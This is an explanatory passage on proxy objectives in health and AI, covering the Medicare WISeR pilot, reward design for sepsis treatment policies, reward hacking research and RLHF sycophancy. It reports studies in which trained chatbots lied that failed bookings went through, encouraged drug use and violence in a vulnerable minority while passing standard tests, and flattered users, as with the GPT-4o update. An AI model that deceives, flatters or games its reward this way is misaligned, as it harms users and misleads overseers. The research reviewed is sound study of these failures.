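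It is also unclear how much of this is due to AI. An engineer quoted in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claimed that CMS employees were making the final decisions and that the technology played little or no part. GAO concluded that, legally, the pilot effectively transfers decisions to the companies, because Medicare's claims processors have to follow what the companies decide. EFF says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies used to train them. The contract gives the company the same reasons to refuse whatever the software does. The finding from economics that strong rewards draw effort away from unmeasured work applies to the company's staff as well as its software.

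### The pilot's status in December 2026

A June 2026 letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026) requested figures that would help settle the argument, namely how often doctors appeal refusals and win, and what share of refused requests Medicare eventually pays for. Olsen (2026), in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, described the letter as one of a series of challenges from lawmakers worried about delays to care. These figures would still leave out patients whose doctors didn't appeal. To measure the effect on them, researchers would have to compare patients' pain, mobility and later hospital visits in the six states with those of similar patients elsewhere.

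The savings may be modest at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* finds that the services make up a small share of Medicare spending on outpatient and doctors' care. Most of the spending on these services is for skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, and it has risen largely because of higher prices. Refusing requests doesn't lower prices, and CMS has separately changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide.

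In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice announcing the pilot to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. In June, a House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the spending bill containing the ban stalled, and Congress passed a temporary law that left the pilot running. Hanson reports that this law expires on 11 December and that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

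At the start of December, WISeR was still operating in all six states. CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031 and may extend it to more services. The agency's planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the possibilities. A delay of several weeks would be much more dangerous for some of these patients than for most people waiting for a back injection.

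## Computational experiments on loss and reward functions in medicine

The auditors of the hospital algorithm tested different labels by training several models on the same patient records. Other researchers have run similar experiments with loss and reward functions, changing the penalties for wrong diagnoses and the rewards for drug doses in intensive care.

### Weighting a missed pneumonia

A missed pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm usually means another test. If a hospital decides that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the obvious way to build this judgement into software is to multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99 during training. Developers often do something like this.

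In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of giving pneumonia more weight in a neural network trained on chest X-rays. In the first, the loss function gave pneumonia images 99 times the weight of other images. In the second, they trained the network with equal weights and applied the 99-to-1 weighting to its finished predictions. They ran each version five times and judged both by the weighted loss on images held out from training.

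Weighted training had a higher average loss (0.805) than ordinary training followed by adjustment (0.749), even though it had been minimising this measure. Even the worst of the five ordinary runs (0.755) had a lower loss than the best of the five weighted runs (0.796).

The adjustment follows the same rule as the referral threshold for a screening tool. If q is the network's estimate of the chance of pneumonia, the software should raise the alarm when

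99q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/100

The software should flag anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 1%, including a patient who is 98% likely to be healthy. If the hospital later changes how it weights the diagnoses, it can move the threshold without retraining the software. When there are several possible diagnoses, the software multiplies each one's probability by its weight and picks the diagnosis with the largest result.

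Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that training does. The network has to learn how likely pneumonia is from the image, and it has to choose what to report given that likelihood. Weighting gives it the right incentive to choose but can weaken its incentive to learn. ("Incentive" here just means how much the loss falls when the network improves.)

With a 99-to-1 weighting, the output that minimises the loss is

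99q / (99q + 1 − q)

| Actual chance of pneumonia (q) | Best output under 99-to-1 weighting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

When pneumonia cases are weighted 99 to 1, the network's best output is already close to 100% once it has found weak signs of pneumonia, and stronger evidence hardly changes it. Under the usual logarithmic loss, with weights that add up to 1, learning enough about an image to raise the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 90% lowers the expected loss by about 0.18 with equal weights, but by only 0.02 with the 99-to-1 weights. Training adjusts the network in proportion to such changes, so weighted training does little to teach it to distinguish possible pneumonia from probable pneumonia.

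The result held on average for three other chest conditions, with improvements of 1.4% to 6.2%, and for photographs of cats and maple trees, with improvements of 27% and 15%. The effect on final decisions was smaller. A weighted score for correct diagnoses rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but didn't change for an enlarged heart. Weighting could also be better for tasks that are very easy to learn, because it strengthens the incentive to learn when probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1.

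The harm of a miss still matters. When Autor and colleagues left out the final adjustment, ordinary training did worse than weighted training. The finding also comes from tasks with many possible answers. Earlier work on yes-or-no classifiers found that it mattered little whether developers accounted for the harm of errors in training or in the final decision, so a tool that looks for a single disease, such as IDx-DR, might gain nothing from the change. A threshold of 1% also works only if the network's small probabilities are accurate. If the network estimates a 0.5% risk for patients whose true risk is 2%, they will be sent home, however well it ranks patients overall.

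### How software learns to choose doses for sepsis

A diagnostic tool makes one decision per image, but many treatments need a new decision every few hours. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either can starve the organs of oxygen. But Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* that giving fluids aggressively can fill the lungs or damage the kidneys even as it restores blood pressure.

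Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to this problem since at least 2017. A recent example, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026), used records of 25,370 intensive care stays at an American hospital.

They divide each stay into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the diagnosis. At each step the patient's *state* is a list of 48 variables, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and urine output. An *action* is a pair of doses, one of fluids and one of vasopressors. Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions. The reward function gives points for what happens next.

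From the records, the software estimates how many points will eventually follow each action in each state:

value of a dose now = reward in this step + 0.99 × value of the best dose in the next step

Applying this rule repeatedly carries later rewards back to the decisions that preceded them. If survival at the end of 18 steps earns 100 points, those points are worth about 84 at the first step. The software's *policy* is to recommend whichever dose has the highest value. The software learns entirely from doctors' past decisions and never treats anyone during training.

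The method is the same whatever the points stand for, so the reward function determines what the policy tries to achieve.

### Three rewards for the same patients

The simplest reward gives points for survival, deducts them for death and gives none before the outcome. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a version that gives 100 points if the patient is alive 90 days after sepsis began, and notes that such a reward is less prone to misspecification than one based on organ failure. But each patient provides only one piece of feedback for perhaps 18 decisions. A strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, so the software needs data from a great many patients to learn which doses helped.

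Even a reward based on survival must specify which deaths count. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, count only deaths in intensive care, because they think a policy should be judged only on outcomes it can control. This makes learning easier, but a patient who leaves intensive care and dies on an ordinary ward two days later counts as a success. Anyone choosing this reward should check that the policy isn't just postponing deaths.

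The second kind of reward gives feedback at every step, using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. This score gives between 0 and 4 points to each of six organ systems, and more points mean worse failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) combined it with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) gives the formula:

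r = C₀ × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero] + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

The three constants are negative, so the policy loses points when organs get worse or fail to recover. The tanh function limits the effect of a very large change in lactate. At the end, the policy gains 15 points if the patient survived intensive care and loses 15 if the patient died.

Tan and colleagues tried a third kind of reward. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the illness and treatment. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read these summaries and score each stay from 1 to 5, where 5 is a good recovery. They then trained a reward function to agree with the resulting rankings. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards for two stays, the basic model puts the chance that the first went better at

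e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A lead of 2 points therefore means a chance of about 88%. Training gives more weight to pairs of stays with a larger gap between their scores, and to summaries with more information about sepsis treatment. The finished reward function calculates points from the patient's state and dose, so it doesn't need the summaries.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the language model's agreement with them was 0.910, and their agreement with each other was 0.917.

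Unlike a survival reward, this method can distinguish a survivor who goes home well from one who leaves dependent on dialysis. But it contains judgements that patients might reject. A score of 1 means a rapid death that treatment might have prevented, and a score of 2 means a prolonged or largely unavoidable one, so the reward function learns to score a slow death higher than a sudden one. That may make sense for judging doctors, since a sudden death is more likely to involve a mistake, but it's much less clear that dying slowly in intensive care is better for the patient.

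Tan and colleagues compared how closely each reward correlated with patient outcomes. In this table, 1 or −1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means none.

| Reward | Death in hospital | Days free of organ support | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Clinical notes | −0.57 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The reward based on notes correlates more strongly with recovery and slightly less strongly with death. Some of its advantage is built in, because the last column is based on where patients went after discharge, which the language model could take into account when it scored the summaries. Shuffling the scores among patients almost eliminated the correlations, so the summaries contain information about how patients fared.

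### When treatment counts as illness

The scoring rules, set out in *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019), show a flaw in the reward based on SOFA. The score for the heart and circulation depends on mean arterial pressure (average blood pressure, in mmHg) or on the drugs the patient is receiving. The most common vasopressor is norepinephrine, dosed in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

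| Circulation | SOFA points |
|---|---|
| Pressure above 70, no drug | 0 |
| Pressure below 70, no drug | 1 |
| Norepinephrine, up to 0.1 | 3 |
| Norepinephrine, above 0.1 | 4 |

(Two points are for dobutamine or a low dose of dopamine.)

An untreated patient whose blood pressure has fallen to 60 scores 1. If a doctor gives her norepinephrine at 0.08 and her pressure rises to 75, as intended, she scores 3, because the highest matching row counts. Her circulation has improved, but her score is two points worse than it would be under a policy that left her untreated.

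The penalty would also persist for a time after the drug was stopped, because the score uses the worst value in each 24 hours. Never starting the drug would avoid the penalty.

SOFA works this way because its designers wanted to describe how ill patients were. Doctors give more norepinephrine to sicker patients, so the dose is a good sign of severity until software starts choosing it to lower the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of problem causal failure. Another example is a system that lowers a patient's temperature without treating the infection.

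How much the flaw matters depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose C₀ is −0.025, C₁ is −0.125 and C₂ is −2. Starting norepinephrine lowers the reward by 0.25 points through SOFA, while leaving the score unchanged at 1 lowers it by 0.025, a difference of 0.225. If the drug lowers lactate by just 0.12 mmol/L compared with no treatment, the reward rises by about 0.24 points, enough to offset the difference. But laboratories don't measure lactate every four hours in every patient. Researchers commonly fill the gaps by repeating the last value, in which case the recorded change is zero and leaving her untreated earns the higher reward.

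The reward for surviving can also correct the problem, because untreated low blood pressure damages other organs and may kill the patient. A reward that consists only of SOFA has neither correction.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates sepsis patients for testing treatment policies, and its reward has the flaw in a stronger form. The reward subtracts the SOFA score, whose cardiovascular part depends only on the vasopressor dose, and a further penalty for vasopressors. The policy's inputs are oxygen saturation, arterial oxygen, bilirubin, consciousness, urine output and lactate, but not blood pressure, which is the main thing vasopressors are supposed to improve.

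There is a case for some penalty on vasopressors, because they have serious side effects and doctors try to use as little as they can. But a developer who wants to discourage overuse should set that penalty deliberately and reward adequate blood pressure separately. Wang and colleagues do something closer to this in a second set of simulations, for patients with acute low blood pressure, with a target range of 65 to 80 mmHg.

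It's uncertain how often the flaw leads to undertreatment. Xu and colleagues report that policies trained on standard rewards tended to give higher doses than those trained on their own reward, which penalizes each intervention. A direct test would train one policy on the usual score and another on a version that replaces dose with blood pressure, then compare what they prescribe for patients with low blood pressure.

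The problem also affects newer versions of the score. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, even a dose of norepinephrine far below 0.1 adds three points if given for an hour. The cardiovascular rules of SOFA-2, a revision published in 2025, still count vasopressors given for at least an hour, according to *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1*.

### Why policies can look better in past records than they are

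In *off-policy evaluation*, researchers use past records to estimate how many points an untested policy would have earned, because using it to treat patients just to see how it performs would be unethical.

Xu and colleagues used this method to compare rewards on 7,501 sepsis patients. The estimated score was −54.5 for doctors, −45.3 for a policy trained only on survival, −13.1 for one trained only on SOFA and −17.7 for one trained on both. A policy trained on their own reward, which a language model wrote to their specification, scored −12.4. They conclude that rewarding steady improvement in a patient's condition produces better treatment policies than rewarding survival alone.

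These scores don't show that fewer patients would die, because they come from another reward function, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. If that function rewards the same short-term measurements as SOFA, the comparison favors a policy trained on SOFA. Tan and colleagues consider such comparisons ill-posed when each policy has learned from a different reward.

The estimates can be wrong even when everyone agrees on the reward. A common method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to past patients whose doctors chose what the policy would have chosen, and there may be very few of them. Among survivors, Xu and colleagues' best policy matched the doctor's combination of doses in 27.7% of steps. At that rate, if matches were independent, only about one patient in 376,000 would match for ten steps in a row. Matches aren't independent, and researchers can let a policy spread its choices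 over several doses, but a few unusual patients can still determine the result.

Doctors also see things that the records leave out. For example, 100 patients might have identical records, but a doctor can tell at the bedside that 80 are stable and 20 are deteriorating. She gives a vasopressor only to the 20. Of the 80 stable patients, 72 survive. Of the 20 treated patients, 12 survive, though only 6 would have survived without the drug.

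The doctor saves 84 of the 100 patients. Software that uses only the records calculates that 90% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients survived, so it recommends treating nobody and predicts 90 survivors, which would be an improvement on the doctor. In fact only 78 would survive, six fewer than the doctor saves.

Choosing the best of many doses makes the estimates even more optimistic. Suppose all 25 combinations are equally good for some patient, and the software's estimates of their value contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest estimate will be about 10 points too high on average. Errors tend to be largest for doses that doctors seldom gave, because the software has few examples to learn from. A policy that selects the dose with the highest estimate will therefore often select one of these.

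Wu and colleagues' results show how misleading the estimates can be. They had general-purpose language models recommend doses for 725 recorded stays. GPT-4.1-mini, with no special training in sepsis, got an estimated value of 6.59, compared with 5.27 for the doctors. But 2.18% of its recommendations counted as overdoses, compared with 0.19% of the doctors' decisions. It also followed treatment guidelines only 81% of the time, while the doctors followed them 95% of the time, so it seems unlikely that the model would treat sepsis better than intensive-care specialists.

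Whether a change looks like an improvement can also depend on the method of estimation. When Wu and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash access to a model that predicts how patients respond to each dose, one estimate of its value rose from 9.09 to 10.01, while another fell from 8.17 to 4.05. A developer who reported only the first estimate could present the change as a success.

Tan and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by testing whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were closer to a policy's recommendations. After adjustment for age, severity and other baseline factors, each additional standard deviation of distance from the notes-based policy was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death. The odds were almost the same for the policies based on survival and on SOFA. Distance from the notes-based policy had the strongest association with days free of organ support,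 with about 0.84 fewer days per standard deviation. These patterns also appeared, more weakly, in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

This is a fairer way to compare rewards because it judges every policy by the same patient outcomes. But it makes good advice hard to distinguish from mild illness. Tan and colleagues' policy recommends minimal treatment for less severely ill patients. Doctors also give little treatment to patients who are recovering, so their doses will be close to the policy's when patients are doing well for other reasons. Adjusting for initial severity doesn't account for patients who got worse later.

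The same problem affects the finding that doctors who departed from the policy gave more drugs. If a policy recommends small doses, most departures from it will be larger doses. The researchers included a policy that chose doses at random, and its links with outcomes were weak or inconsistent. A more demanding comparison would use a policy that always recommended the smallest dose. If that policy also appeared to save lives, the result would reflect how ill the patients were.

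### Simulated patients and correlated proxies

Researchers can run a policy on a simulated patient and observe the result instead of guessing it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran policies in four settings, including a simulation of type 1 diabetes in which software adjusts a patient's insulin every few minutes. They gave the software a proxy reward and tracked the true reward separately. In the diabetes simulation, the two rewards differed in how they accounted for dangerous glucose levels and the cost of care.

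They also varied the software's capability, for example by using larger networks or training them for longer. More capable systems often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward fell suddenly once capability passed a certain point, so a developer who had tested only the weaker version would have had no warning.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) proposed a remedy in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a reference policy already in use, such as doctors' ordinary practice, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference policy. In their version of the diabetes simulation, the proxy prioritised the cost of treatment and the true reward measured the danger to the patient's health.

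Their remedy is to penalise the new policy for moving too far from the old one. To measure the distance, take each combination of patient state and dose and divide how often it occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the old one. Subtract 1, square the result and average over the old policy. Call the square root of that average D. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and both are measured in standard deviations under the old policy, then

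gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

For example, doctors had given 60% of patients the low dose of the blood-pressure drug described earlier, 39% the medium dose and 1% the high dose, which makes people faint. In this case, r was 0.83.

Suppose a cautious policy moves half of the low-dose patients to the medium dose. D is 0.62 and the proxy rises by 0.59, so the formula guarantees that welfare rises by at least 0.29. Welfare actually rises by 0.59. Now suppose the policy gives everyone the high dose. The proxy rises by 3.1, but D is almost 10 because everyone now gets a dose that 1% of patients used to get. By the formula, welfare could fall by as much as 3.0, and it falls by 2.7.

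Developers of language models commonly use a similar penalty, which compares how likely the two policies are to take each action. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that the policies lead to. This matters in medicine because small changes in each dose can add up and leave a patient in a very different condition. In their experiments, which included the diabetes simulation, their penalty generally prevented reward hacking better than the usual one.

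The remedy keeps a policy close to current practice, so the policy can't improve on that practice much. The formula gives no protection if the proxy correlated with welfare only because of something the developer failed to notice. The developer also has to choose the size of the penalty without knowing r, since measuring r requires the true reward.

Work on sepsis now uses related precautions, with Tan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues training their policies with algorithms that discourage doses for which the records contain little evidence. These algorithms address errors in estimating a dose's value, but they don't correct a reward based on the wrong measure. A reward based on SOFA still penalizes a policy trained this way for starting norepinephrine.

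Wang and colleagues have also applied simulation to sepsis. They built models of 770 patients from hospital records and tested policies on 70 of them. With decisions made at fixed intervals, policies trained on a patient's own model reached an average SOFA score of 6.41, compared with 7.96 for policies trained on a model of the whole population. They also kept lactate at a safe level 97% of the time, compared with 89%. But the lower SOFA score is hard to interpret as a gain in health, because a policy can lower this version of the score directly by giving less vasopressor.

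The diabetes simulator draws on decades of research into how the body handles glucose and insulin. The sepsis models rely much more on what happened to patients under the doses their doctors chose, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this data can't establish how those patients would have responded to other doses. Checking the models against another hospital's records wouldn't solve the problem, because those records also lack the outcomes of treatments the patients didn't receive. Stronger evidence would have to come from experiments that change the treatment, such as clinical trials.

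## Experiments with language models trained on user approval

Researchers who train software to treat sepsis can base its rewards on blood tests and patient survival. Developers of chatbots that advise people about symptoms, savings or marriages seldom learn what happened to those people afterwards, so they often reward answers that users like.

### From ratings to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers then usually train it further with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

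1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Step 2 usually uses the same formula that turned rankings of sepsis patients into rewards. Under this formula, an answer that 73% of raters prefer to another should score about 1 point higher.

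Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what step 3 does to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. With the usual penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour, the ideal result of training is that

new chance of an answer is proportional to old chance × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a man tells a chatbot, wrongly, that antibiotics will cure his cold. Before RLHF, 20% of the chatbot's possible answers agree with him. If raters prefer agreement by 73 to 27, agreeing answers score 1 point more, and their share rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. If raters preferred correction by the same margin, the share would fall to 8% and then 3%.

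Light training makes agreeing answers more common if they score higher on average than other answers, and less common if they score lower. With heavier training, agreeing answers can become more common despite a lower average if a few of them have extremely high scores. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing answers, just large enough to keep their share from rising. In the example, the penalty would be 1 point. But the developer needs a way to tell users' false beliefs from true ones. A patient who corrects a chatbot about her own prescription should be able to change its answer, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable.

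All this assumes that raters prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on three public datasets of people's choices between answers. HH-RLHF comes from paid raters who imagined they had asked the questions, Chatbot Arena comes from people voting on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment comes from raters in five countries. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

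| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless because it appears when the user is right. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where people judged answers to their own questions. Those who were wrong about a moral or personal matter clearly favoured answers that took their side. Paid raters did this much less, and the international raters did not do it at all.

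### Why approval can differ from benefit

A woman who finds a lump may be grateful to a chatbot that tells her it is probably nothing, then learn months later that it was cancer. A saver who hears that a fund has never had a bad year feels reassured at the time and discovers the risk in the next crash. A man who complains about his sister may be pleased to hear that he was right, but his sister isn't there to give her side.

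*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a common explanation for these cases. The benefit of advice depends on what happens after the user acts on it, but an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the advice has just influenced those expectations. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making the user more optimistic, which is often easier than giving better advice.

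The errors in these ratings all favour answers that make people too hopeful, so a developer can't average them out by collecting more ratings, as they could with random noise. More ratings of the same kind would only teach the chatbot more reliably to raise people's hopes.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings are free for the company to collect, which makes them a tempting training signal. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a developer trains a model directly on these ratings.

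The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the tests. Other language models played the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. In another, they asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. Other users wanted advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, or asked politically loaded questions. After each round of conversations, training made answers like those that had earned a thumbs up more likely and other answers less likely. The next round used the updated model.

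Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged violence and drug use in users who wanted encouragement. It also told people that failed bookings had gone through, because users tended to give a thumbs down when it admitted the error.

Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran versions in which only a minority of users did. Even when that minority was 2%, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while advising the rest properly. It could tell the two groups apart by background details, such as a note that the patient was easily convinced. The result held when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

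Such behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of missing every vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, and showed none at all when 2% of users were vulnerable.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether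 they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The experiment can't show how many real people would reward bad advice, because the researchers set up the simulated users to reward it. The setting about trying something harmful was especially artificial, since users who went ahead always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The models were small by the standards of 2026, although the result was the same with a model more than three times the size. The experiment does show that ordinary training can teach a model to identify the people who reward harmful answers and treat them differently, without anyone intending it.

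### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to collect the rating later. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so they simulate the consequences:

1. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a television.
2. A language model acting as a *world model* simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
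3. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares the conversation with another one and picks the better.
4. Developers train the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

The world model predicts the outcome without relying on what the chatbot told the user, so false claims about the television can't improve the simulated outcome, even if the world model makes mistakes.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and eight features each, while the user had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the user's utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,800 when a suitable product cost $1,500 would score 0.83.

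A chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. At least 71% of its customers must have bought something unsuitable, since only an unsuitable purchase gives negative utility. The chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome had a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average utility, 0.18. When a smaller and less accurate model simulated the outcomes, average utility was 0.12.

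Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, which were trained on ratings collected in different ways. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
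|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The participants could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. Their immediate ratings very slightly favored the chatbot that misled people, so a company relying on those ratings would have had a slight reason to choose it.

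Shopping is a favourable case for this method because the table showed whether a television had the right resolution. A world model that simulated medical advice would need to predict how a disease progresses. If it wrongly predicted that antibiotics cure colds, training would reward a chatbot for recommending them. Long-term advice is harder still. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings get closer to the ideal as the simulated period gets longer, but the improvement can be slow. With welfare discounted at 3% a year and no fixed end date, everything after the first ten years carries 74% of the total weight. An evaluator would have to see decades of simulated retirement to judge advice about a pension.

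### What flattering advice does to people

Advice about a quarrel between friends can't be checked against a table of features. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Eleven widely used language models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature.

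Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot instructed either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. Those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

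In the other experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical advice.

These results are strong evidence that one conversation can change what people intend to do, but it's less clear how much the change harms them. Being less willing to apologise is bad only for someone who owes an apology. In the imagined conflicts, the community verdict was that the person did owe one, but in the real conflicts the researchers had no independent judgement of who was at fault. The researchers also compared endorsement with disapproval, so some of the difference may have come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite.

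In a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Those assigned a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. A separate experiment found that a single sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more. When 500 other participants tried three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one over a neutral and a challenging one, typically because they felt it understood them.

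A company might respond by warning people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some of them saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the chatbot less and want to use it less, but it didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The data don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little support for disclosing an adviser's bias as a way to deal with it.

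The label experiment used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side, following the method of Cheng and colleagues. Because the flattery came from instructions, its effect on people should not depend much on which model delivers it. How often models flatter people without such instructions may depend more on the model, and the 51% figure applies to models available in 2025.

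More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, while adding a long stretch of unrelated text slightly lowered it. A financial or medical chatbot needs information about its user to give good advice, so a developer can't simply leave the profile out.

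### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users so noticeably that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

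The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

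Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checked safety and tried the update on a small number of users. The results looked good, and the users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the update based on the users' positive response.

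The trial on users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, and the new reward had trained the model to earn that kind of approval. A hospital would make the same mistake if it trained software to lower SOFA scores and then judged the software by those scores.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block releases for bad behaviour even when users like the product. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

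OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The shopping experiment suggests that this is an improvement, provided users find out how the advice worked out. But someone whose chatbot talked her out of reconciling with her sister may never learn what she missed, and may remain satisfied with the chatbot for years.

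### Written specifications

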